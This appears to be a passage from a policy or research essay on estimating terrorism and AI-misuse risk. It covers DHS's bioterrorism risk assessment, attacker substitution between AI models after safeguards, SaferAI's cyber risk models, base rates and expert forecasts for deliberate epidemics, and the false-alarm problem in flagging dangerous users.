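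Finally, the assessment gave officials little help with decisions. DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total, so the risks added up to 1. An agent responsible for 40 percent of the risk would look the same on the chart whether the total was ten expected deaths a year or 10,000. A new defence that halved the risk from every agent would not change the chart.

DHS replied to a draft of the report, and some of its points were good. According to DHS (2008), White House officials had asked for relative risks, and the department could easily remove the scaling. It said that the disease model the committee criticised was mainly a proposal for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. The committee had said that mathematical errors corrupted the results, but DHS could find only one real error, which did not affect the ranking.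 DHS also defended the ranges, arguing that without them leaders would have taken a ranking from 1 to 28 as settled. Both sides are partly right about the ranges, since averages are enough to calculate expected deaths but can't show that two agents might belong in the opposite order.

DHS responded to the main objection by saying that its experts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. One committee member had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. DHS also thought the committee's alternative overestimated how clever terrorists were. Even the US government, after a decade of work on its models, could not always predict how much harm a biological attack would do. Analysts would therefore need to know how much harm terrorists *believed* each attack would do, and DHS had no such data.

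An expert who thinks carefully about terrorists' aims may give a good probability for an attack on today's defences, but that probability doesn't show what the terrorists would do if the government strengthened one of those defences. Experts would have to give new probabilities for each defence the government was considering. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities, which is some reassurance about the ranking but doesn't show how terrorists would adapt.

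### The defender–attacker–defender model

Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, had his own proposal for the problem, as DHS pointed out. He and two colleagues later published a version of it in *Intelligent adversary risk analysis*. It has three decisions:

1. The defender invests, for example in vaccines or detectors.
2. The attacker observes the investments and chooses the attack that best serves its aims.
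3. The defender responds with what it has already bought. It can't distribute a vaccine that it never stockpiled.

In this model, chance still affects whether an attack succeeds, whether the authorities detect it, and what effects it has, but it no longer determines what the attacker does. Analysts solve the problem backwards. For each investment the defender could make, they work out the defender's best response to each attack, and then which attack the attacker would choose. They then select the investment that leaves the defender with the least harm.

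The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a stricter version, in which the attacker always chooses the attack with the highest expected damage:

best investment = the one with the smallest value of (the largest expected damage from any attack, after the best response)

Parnell and his colleagues tested their model on invented data. The test shows that analysts can do the calculation, but not that real terrorists choose their attacks the way the model assumes.

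### Why fixed probabilities can mislead

Gerald Brown, who was also on the committee, and Tony Cox, the critic of risk matrices, describe this problem in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In their hypothetical example, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn of the ranking. The attackers avoid the top two because the government will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem too hard, so they choose the third. Because of the ranking, the attacks that the experts considered most likely now have no chance of happening.

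A valid objection to this example is that attackers would need to know the defender's estimates, which governments usually keep secret. The 2006 assessment, for instance, was classified. But the objection doesn't apply to another of Brown and Cox's examples, in which the attacker knows nothing about the estimates.

An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of working and plan B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. With no defenses in place, the attacker should prefer B, so protecting heavily against B is the best choice if the attacker won't switch plans in response.

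But suppose that the attacker can do some research first and find out whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, and then the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Brown and Cox calculate that heavy protection against B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while light protection against both would save 576,000. Their figures also give the expected deaths in two other cases:

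| What the attacker can find out | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The right defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Here that is light protection against both plans, although this choice would lead to an extra 60,000 deaths if the attacker could not learn anything.

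In the bottom row, the attacker gives up 28 percent of the time after finding that neither plan would work. Better information can therefore prevent some attacks. If an AI model made would-be attackers better at judging their own plans, some might drop a bad plan they would otherwise have tried.

Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two types of attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
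|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that A is the greater weakness. In fact, B is easier for both groups, and A has the higher total only because skilled attackers usually choose it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and skilled attackers move to B, their success rate will rise from 50 to about 91 percent. (Brown and Cox don't explain why skilled attackers preferred A to begin with. Perhaps a success there was worth more to them.)

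Misuse reports from AI companies could mislead in the same way. If skilled people mostly use one company's model and beginners use another's, the first model will seem more dangerous even if the second would help both groups more.

### When game theory models the wrong game

Game theory studies choices that depend on what others will do, so it seems well suited to attackers who adapt. But its standard models assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's options and aims, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Terrorists and governments know much less about each other than that. Analysts can therefore solve a game correctly and still give bad advice, because the game misrepresents what the attackers want, know or can do.

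If analysts assume that a terrorist group wants to kill as many people as possible, their model may predict a biological attack that the group has no interest in trying.

The National Academies have a partial answer to this. If the defender prepares for an attacker who wants to maximise deaths, and the real attacker wants something else, the result should be no worse for the defender than the model predicted. That is true of the attacks in the model, but the model does not cover attacks that nobody thought to include. The defender may also have spent money preparing for an unlikely attack when the same money would have saved more lives elsewhere.

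Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between game theory and the older methods. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that it drops the assumption of common knowledge. Analysts describe their uncertainty about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, then calculate how likely the attacker is to make each choice. Unlike DHS's probabilities, theirs change when the defences change. The analysts still have to guess at the attacker's aims, so the method doesn't solve the shortage of data that DHS complained about.

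### A safeguard on one of two AI models

The same problem arises when an AI developer adds a safeguard. Suppose attackers can use either of two AI models for the same kind of attack. Attempts succeed 20 percent of the time with the first model and 15 percent of the time with the second. At present, 80 percent of attackers use the first model and 20 percent use the second, so the overall success rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 19 percent.

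The first model's developer then adds a safeguard that cuts its success rate to 5 percent. How much this helps depends on what the attackers do next.

| Attackers' behaviour | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| They keep to the 80–20 split | 19% | 7% |
| Half of the first model's users switch | 19% | 11% |
| They always use the better model | 20% | 15% |

An analyst who holds the attackers' choices fixed will attribute a fall of 12 percentage points to the safeguard. If attackers always use the better model, the fall is only five points, and a much weaker safeguard that cut the first model's success rate to 15 percent would have worked just as well.

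The assumption about switching can also change which of two policies is better. Suppose a government could instead require a modest safeguard on both models, which would cut each success rate to 12 percent. This policy is worse than the strong safeguard on one model if attackers' choices are fixed (12 percent against 7 percent), but better if attackers always use the better model (12 percent against 15 percent).

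Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Some won't know which model is better, and some may give up when the first one refuses. But switching can be very easy. The platform in Anthropic's first biology case switched models automatically, so users didn't have to choose a second one. Attackers also don't need to see a developer's risk estimates to adapt this way, because they can see when a model refuses to help.

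### SaferAI's models of cyberattack risk

The nonprofit SaferAI has built some of the most detailed public models of AI misuse. An early version, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered one scenario, in which criminals attack a large company. By December 2025 there were nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected loss in each one like this:

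annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

AI can change all four terms. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide an attack into steps from a standard list of 14 types of attacker activity. They leave out any step whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. They first estimate each term for attackers without AI, using past incidents and other data. Then they ask experts how each term would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from a public benchmark, but nothing harder.

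This takes a lot of work. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others, and revise them. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

The researchers could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

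The AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to lower the loss in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because Claude estimated that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because it gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the highest values. The second reason is unrelated to AI's real effect on attacks. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and no data yet show how a benchmark score translates into success at a step of a real attack.

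Experts may also simply accept the numbers they receive. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on this. The researchers gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check tested only one person.

### Dependence between steps

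SaferAI's researchers ask for the chance of success at each step, given success at the previous one, which is much better than treating the steps as unrelated. Suppose that half of attackers are skilled and have a 90 percent chance at each of three steps, while the rest have a 10 percent chance at each. The average chance at each step is 50 percent, so an analyst who treats the steps as unrelated will multiply the three averages and get 12.5 percent. The true chance of completing all three steps is 36.5 percent, because the skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step.

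An expert who accounts for only the previous step will get about 34 percent. The small remaining error arises because an attacker who has succeeded twice is even more likely to be skilled than one who has succeeded once. Each of SaferAI's scenarios also specifies the attacker's capability, which should make the differences in skill smaller than in this example.

More seriously, the models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed. Experts can raise both estimates when they consider a more capable AI. But if a company improves its defences and an analyst lowers the chance of success at one step, the number of attackers stays the same, so the model leaves out both the attackers who give up and those who move to another target.

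SaferAI looked for one kind of movement between targets by modelling attacks on small and large ones separately. If AI let criminals take on better-defended companies, more of them should attack large ones. The ransomware estimates showed little sign of this. In the infrastructure estimates, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

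### Substitution between AI models

SaferAI assumes in its risk models that attackers have full access to an AI of a given ability, without specifying which company made it. Attackers might get around the AI's safeguards or modify a model they have downloaded. Because the risk models leave out any effect of safeguards, they don't overstate how much one company's safeguard helps. They can help estimate how much risk there would be if attackers had an AI this capable, but not how much a developer's own safeguard reduces that risk.

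Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's abilities. This term will matter more as safeguards improve, but used carelessly, it would bring back the error of treating attackers' choices as fixed. If a safeguard cut the chance of access to one model from 100 to 25 percent, multiplying by the new term would cut the estimated loss by three quarters, even if attackers could switch to a freely available model that was nearly as good.

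Their method can already deal with substitution better through the benchmark score, which an analyst can enter as a range to represent attackers who use several models. Whenever a safeguard changed, the analyst would have to consider which model each attacker would use next and adjust the range. The benefit of a safeguard would depend on the gap in ability between the protected model and the best one that attackers could still use. If a model with the same abilities became free to download six months later, most of that benefit would last only six months.

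The estimate also depends on the rule for combining alternatives. SaferAI's method has one rule for attackers who can try every option and another for those who can try only one. In the example with two AI models, an attacker who can try both has a 32 percent chance of succeeding at least once before the safeguard is added (1 − 0.8 × 0.85) and a 19 percent chance afterward (1 − 0.95 × 0.85). Both calculations treat the two attempts as independent. If attackers usually fail for a reason that neither model can fix, such as a lack of practical skill, a second model will help them less than these calculations imply.

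## Estimating the probability of very rare attacks

An event tree needs a probability at every branch, but for the worst attacks there are few or no past cases to base one on. A forecaster can count how often the event has happened, extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind, or ask experts. For a human-caused epidemic, these methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

### Counting when nothing has happened

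A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases. As far as anyone knows, nobody has deliberately caused a large epidemic in the past 50 years, but a base rate of zero over that period doesn't mean the chance of such an attack is zero.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If the annual chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n:

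upper limit = 3 ÷ 50 = 6 percent a year

If the attack rate were above this limit, a record with this few attacks would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Much lower rates fit the record even better, so the limit is not a best estimate.

For a best guess, forecasters often use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years:

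estimate = (0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) = 1.9 percent a year

Laplace's rule assumes that before seeing any data, you thought every annual probability from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, which hardly anyone thinks about epidemics. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5 ÷ 51, or about 1 percent. More years without an event wouldn't show which is better, because while the count is zero, the Jeffreys estimate is always about half of Laplace's.

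### Which epidemics belong in the count

The estimate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster chooses to count. A forecaster could count only deliberate epidemics or all human-caused epidemics, including those caused by laboratory accidents.

The wider class has two disputed members. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from about 1950, so many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists the outbreak as a potential accidental release. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals.

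| What the forecaster counts, 1977–2026 | Events | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate epidemics | 0 | 1.9% a year |
| Human-caused epidemics, including the 1977 influenza | 1 | 3.8% a year |
| The same, also including Covid-19 | 2 | 5.8% a year |

The estimate triples without any new information about terrorists. A forecaster who is unsure whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory can count it in proportion to that probability. A 30 percent chance would add 0.3 events, for a total of 1.3 and an estimate of 4.4 percent.

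The 1977 influenza is also just inside the 50-year window. If Covid-19 were natural, starting the window in 1978 would exclude the influenza and lower the estimate for human-caused epidemics from 3.8 to 2 percent. People tend to choose 50 years because it is a round number, so they may not notice this effect.

The right reference class depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A counterterrorism agency needs the rate of deliberate attacks, and data on laboratory accidents are almost no help in estimating it. An AI developer might reasonably care about both, since a model that helps more people work with viruses could also lead to more accidents.

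Righetti uses a much narrower class, epidemics that a "lone wolf" starts on purpose and that kill more than 10,000 people. "Lone wolf" here covers groups of up to five people who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. No such epidemic has ever happened, so Righetti estimates six quantities separately, much as in an event tree, using bioterrorism cases, reference classes from other fields, a survey and interviews. The result is a 0.15 percent chance per year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

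Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10 percent of people with science and engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the estimate rises to 1 percent a year, with an interval from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

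The top of Righetti's second interval is more than 80 times the bottom, while AI multiplies the central estimate by only about seven. The sevenfold increase could still be more reliable than either estimate. If only half as many people want to start an epidemic as Righetti thinks, both estimates halve and the increase is still sevenfold.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Counting only catastrophes leaves out the thousands of smaller attacks, which may contain information about the large ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely it was that at least one would kill as many people as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York. They used a figure of 2,749 deaths for that attack.

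Their method relies on the fact that deaths from terrorism have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in quantities such as height. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest attack in the data, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, whereas nobody is six times as tall as the second-tallest person.

One common heavy-tailed curve is the power law. In the version that fits these data, an attack that kills at least ten people has this chance of killing at least x:

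chance = (x ÷ 10)^−1.4

Every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 25 times rarer. So of the attacks that kill at least ten people, about one in 25 kills at least 100, one in 630 kills at least 1,000, and one in 2,600 kills at least 2,749.

Clauset and Woodard made their estimate like this:

1. They removed the September 11 attack from the data, so that it couldn't raise the estimate of its own probability.
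2. They drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks. The same attack could come up more than once.
3. They fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in the sample and calculated the chance that at least one attack would reach 2,749 deaths.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times. The average was their estimate, and the spread showed how uncertain it was.

Under the power law, each deadly attack had about a 0.0027 percent chance of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, this gives a 30 percent chance of at least one that large. Other curves gave different estimates.

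| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The paper's headline range of 11 to 35 percent covers only the central estimates. The intervals around them run from 6 to 67 percent, and when Clauset and Woodard modelled each type of weapon separately and combined the results, they got 56 percent. All these figures support their main conclusion that an attack of this size wasn't extremely unlikely, but they are less useful to an insurer or planner who needs to know whether the chance was nearer 11 or 56 percent.

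More data might not help much, because the curves fit the existing attacks about equally well and differ mainly for very large attacks, of which there are almost none. In a reply to critics, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue for giving the power law some priority because it is the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism could produce it. They also admit that statisticians have no clear rule for deciding where the tail begins. A high starting point leaves few attacks to fit, but a low one includes attacks that may follow a different pattern.

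Critics also doubted that attacks are independent and come from a single unchanging distribution, according to Paddock (2013) in *Editorial*. This assumption is clearly false in detail, since terrorists copy each other and governments respond to them, but Clauset and Woodard think it holds well enough for the whole world over several decades.

They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. If there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another one that size was between 19 and 46 percent, depending on the curve. With 400 a year it was 4 to 12 percent, and with 10,000 a year it was 64 to 94 percent. No such attack happened, which counts somewhat against the highest figures, but even a forecast of 46 percent leaves a 54 percent chance of a decade without one. The number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did. This result is more useful because governments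 can do something about the number of attacks.

### Does the old tail survive a new technology?

Extrapolation assumes that the process behind the attacks stays roughly the same, and Clauset and Woodard list technology among the things that could change it. Some evidence suggests that the pattern is stable. Clauset and Woodard's estimate was similar when they used only attacks before 1998, and the power law persisted as suicide attacks became more common and many terrorist groups disappeared.

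But terrorists mostly used guns, bombs and fire throughout that period. Unlike a bomb, which can kill only the people near it, a contagious disease can keep spreading after the attacker is dead. Biological attacks have also been rare at every size, so they contribute very little to the curve. Using the curve to estimate the chance of a deliberate epidemic means assuming that death tolls from biological attacks follow the same pattern as those from conventional attacks.

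AI could change the forecast by increasing the number of attacks or by making a larger share of them extremely deadly, which would give the distribution a heavier tail. If AI doubled the number of attacks, a small chance of catastrophe would roughly double. If it lowered the exponent in the formula from 1.4 to 1.2, the share of attacks killing at least 2,749 people, among those killing at least ten, would rise from one in 2,600 to about one in 850.

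Statisticians would need data on about 200 attacks with at least ten deaths each to detect a change of that size. At the 2007 rate, that many happen in a little over a year, so statisticians could notice fairly quickly if ordinary terrorism were becoming deadlier. They could not do the same for biological attacks, because there is no prospect of 200 that deadly to learn from.

### What earlier surveys of experts got wrong

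If neither counting nor extrapolation works, forecasters are left with expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probability estimates. Experts can draw on evidence that isn't in any dataset, such as how hard the laboratory work is, but the method's record on terrorism is discouraging.

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is an early example of asking experts for such estimates. Richard Lugar, a US senator, sent questions to 132 national security experts and received 85 replies. The median answer was a 10 percent chance of a major biological terrorist attack within five years and 20 percent within ten. Answers to the ten-year question ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Lugar concluded that the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack might be as high as 70 percent over ten years.

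None of these attacks had happened when Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the results in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and they call the experts' predictive ability poor. That is a little harsh on the median biology expert, whose estimate of a 20 percent chance of an attack per decade implies an 80 percent chance of none. It is fairer to the suspiciously large number of experts who chose the range from 50 to 59 percent. If the chance had really been 55 percent per decade, the chance of two decades in a row without an attack would have been only about 20 percent.

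Some of the experts who answered around 50 percent probably meant "I don't know". The question was also ambiguous, because an attack with "numerous fatalities" could mean 20 deaths or 20,000. The survey did not collect the experts' reasoning, so there is no way to find out why one said 0 and another 100. Booker and colleagues estimated that the type of weapon and the length of time explained only 8 percent of the variation in the answers.

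Lugar had warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". He wanted it to draw attention to the spread of weapons. Most of the documents that later cited the survey left out his warning.

Ten years later, the US government was reviewing research that might help someone make a biological weapon. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) pointed out that such a review first needs an estimate of how likely biological weapons are to threaten the country, a type of assessment they called "fraught with uncertainty".

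The probability of a very rare attack is hard to estimate partly because people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, according to research cited in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. Averaging many answers doesn't necessarily remove this bias. An expert who answers 1 percent because anything lower feels unreasonable will overstate a true risk of 0.1 percent tenfold.

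Good forecasters seem able to do better than this. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted in a US Holocaust Memorial Museum account of his research, found that using precise numbers improved their accuracy most when the probabilities were very small.

Newer procedures are also meant to correct the faults in Lugar's survey. SaferAI's cyber risk models, for example, use the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts give a range as well as a best guess. Murray and colleagues say that giving a range reduces overconfidence.

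### The 2025 forecasts of AI and epidemics

The largest study of this kind on AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various abilities by early 2026.

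| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are encouraging because the experts thought known safeguards, including keeping the most capable models closed-weight, could remove about 90 percent of the added risk.

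The baseline of 0.3 percent a year is much lower than a simple count would suggest. At that rate, there would be about a 14 percent chance of at least one human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 50 years, and only a 1 percent chance of two. Anyone who believes that the 1977 influenza and Covid-19 were both human-caused, and that both passed that death toll, should find 0.3 percent hard to accept unless laboratories have become much safer.

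The experts also estimated slightly less risk if half of non-experts could make influenza than if AI did well on a written test, even though the first would be a far bigger change. This suggests that many of them were expressing a general worry about how good AI had become at biology, without distinguishing much between the scenarios.

A conditional forecast can reflect what the condition is evidence of, as well as what it causes. If you learned in early 2026 that AI had matched top virologists, you would also conclude that AI in general was advancing quickly, and you might raise your forecast for that reason alone.

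The condition had already been met. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5 percent. Yet when the institute surveyed another group of experts and superforecasters for its next study, after August 2025, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The groups were different, and some people may not have heard about o3's result, but people seem to react more strongly to a capability when asked to imagine it than when it arrives.

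### Testing the forecasters on the Active Site trial

In the next study, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, so their forecasts could be checked against what happened.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
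| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual share who completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five successes among the 76 people in the internet group are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 15 percent, so the overall forecast of 12 percent may have been right. The range for the AI group is about 1 to 13 percent, well below the forecast of 27 percent, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how much AI would help.

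Virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. The comparison between groups is weak, though, because none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, and the superforecasters' lead rests on a single trial. Superforecasters may also be more inclined to give low numbers, which makes them more accurate whenever the true answer is low. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* discusses a 2022 tournament that included 14 questions about biological risk, in which superforecasters also generally gave lower estimates than the experts.

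The trial changed people's forecasts of an outbreak only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Such a small change is sensible if novices account for only a small part of the danger.

It also makes sense because the question wasn't specifically about terrorism. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, and a trial with novices has little bearing on whether a virus will escape from a professional laboratory. A forecaster who attributed 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points to accidents could halve their estimate of the risk from terrorists and still lower the total only to 0.25 percent. Future surveys should ask about accidents and attacks separately, so that readers can tell which risk a forecaster has changed their mind about.

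Doing well on the trial doesn't prove that someone can forecast epidemics. The 15 most accurate people had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18 percent before they saw the results, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone else. That difference is small, given that the middle half of all forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of risk researchers, treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much AI helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

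### Questions that resolve sooner

Ten years without an epidemic would barely show which forecaster is right. Suppose one says 0.3 percent a year and another says 1.5 percent. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two forecasts predicted the quiet decade:

(0.985 ÷ 0.997)¹⁰ = 0.89

If you had initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, you would now give the higher one a 47 percent chance. It would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. An epidemic would be more informative, favouring the higher forecast by five to one, but the aim is to prevent one.

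Forecasters therefore need intermediate questions that resolve within a year or two and whose answers should change the final estimate. Parry and colleagues asked people how likely an outbreak would be if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 percent of the internet group. The median forecast roughly doubled, to 0.7 percent.

Committing to answers like this in advance makes forecasters easier to hold to account. It also allows a check on their consistency, because a forecast should equal the average of what it would become under each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Anyone who would raise their forecast after bad news should therefore be prepared to lower it after good news. Suppose someone's forecast is 0.3 percent, and they see a one in ten chance that the new trial will give that alarming result and raise their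 forecast to 0.7 percent. The other results must then lower it to about 0.26 percent on average.

The question's possible answers also have to be far enough apart for a trial to distinguish them. After seeing the first trial's results, forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. In a trial of the same size, that is about five people compared with eight or nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. A result of 25 percent would be about 19 people, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

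### Finding one dangerous user in ten million

Base rates matter just as much when a company tries to identify dangerous individuals. Suppose (the rates are invented) that an AI service has 1.2 billion users and that one in ten million of them, or 120 people, wants to carry out a biological attack. A filter that catches all 120 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would also flag about 12 million harmless users.

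With a false alarm rate of one in 100, the filter will flag about 12 million innocent people. Even if it catches all 120 dangerous users, which a real filter would not, only one flagged user in 100,000 will be dangerous. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

Human reviewers can't easily fix this. Spending ten minutes on each of the 12 million flagged accounts would take two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 full-time staff. Adding a second filter with its own 1 percent false alarm rate would cut the 12 million to 120,000 only if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. They probably wouldn't, because a vaccine researcher who sets off one filter is likely to set off the other.

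Whether the filter is worth having depends on what happens to the people it flags. If the model just declines to answer one question, 12 million false alarms may be tolerable. If the company closes accounts or calls the police, it will harm a huge number of innocent people for every attacker it finds.

The company can make each flag more likely to be correct by choosing a narrower reference class. Suppose only 1.2 million users ever ask detailed questions about dangerous viruses, and all 120 attackers are among them. The base rate is then one in 10,000, and the same filter would flag about 12,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 100 would be correct. The false alarm rate would probably be higher than 1 percent in this group, because the group contains most of the legitimate scientists whose questions look like an attacker's.

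## Cyberattacks and the limits of the terrorism comparison

Forecasters have thousands of cyberattacks to count but no deliberate epidemics. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly. That is about 40 a month in one country, excluding attacks on ordinary companies.

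Few cyberattackers are terrorists. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on infrastructure to hostile states. Criminals seeking money carry out most attacks on ordinary businesses, and their aims are easier to predict than a terrorist group's. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, will usually attack whoever looks easy to break into and able to pay.

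Cyberattacks also take much less time and money to attempt than attacks with biological weapons. A criminal who can't get into one company can try another the same afternoon. Criminals and the analysts who study them therefore learn quickly what works.

With this much data, analysts can estimate the base rate itself, not just an upper limit. If incidents arrived independently at 40 a month, the monthly count would usually be within about six of that, so a rise to 60 would stand out almost at once. But incidents come in clusters, because one flaw in a popular product can expose hundreds of organisations, so analysts might need several months to be sure the rate had risen. That is still far less than the centuries it could take to choose between two forecasts of an epidemic.

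The advantage of having many past incidents to learn from disappears for the worst cyberattacks. Nobody has cut off a large country's electricity for a month by hacking, and forecasters can learn little about how likely that is from hundreds of data thefts. To estimate that probability, they have to extrapolate or ask experts, as they do for epidemics.

### What the counts miss

Many victims of cyberattacks don't report them, and some never notice them. Underreporting doesn't distort trends much if the missing share stays the same. If victims report one attack in five every year, twice as many attacks will still produce twice as many reports. But if there are 1,000 attacks a year and a new law raises the reporting rate from 20 to 30 percent, the count will rise from 200 to 300 even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

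AI could change the share of cyberattacks that defenders detect. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that these attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. They may make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks. If later tools are quieter, which the NCSC thinks possible, the number of detected attacks could fall while the total rises.

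Investigators also have to establish who carried out an attack and whether AI helped. A developer can see what its own users do, but not what someone does with a downloaded model on their own computer, so some AI-assisted attacks will look like ordinary ones. Horne's figure of three-quarters has a similar weakness, because states will seem responsible for too large a share of attacks if investigators work harder on those they suspect came from a state.

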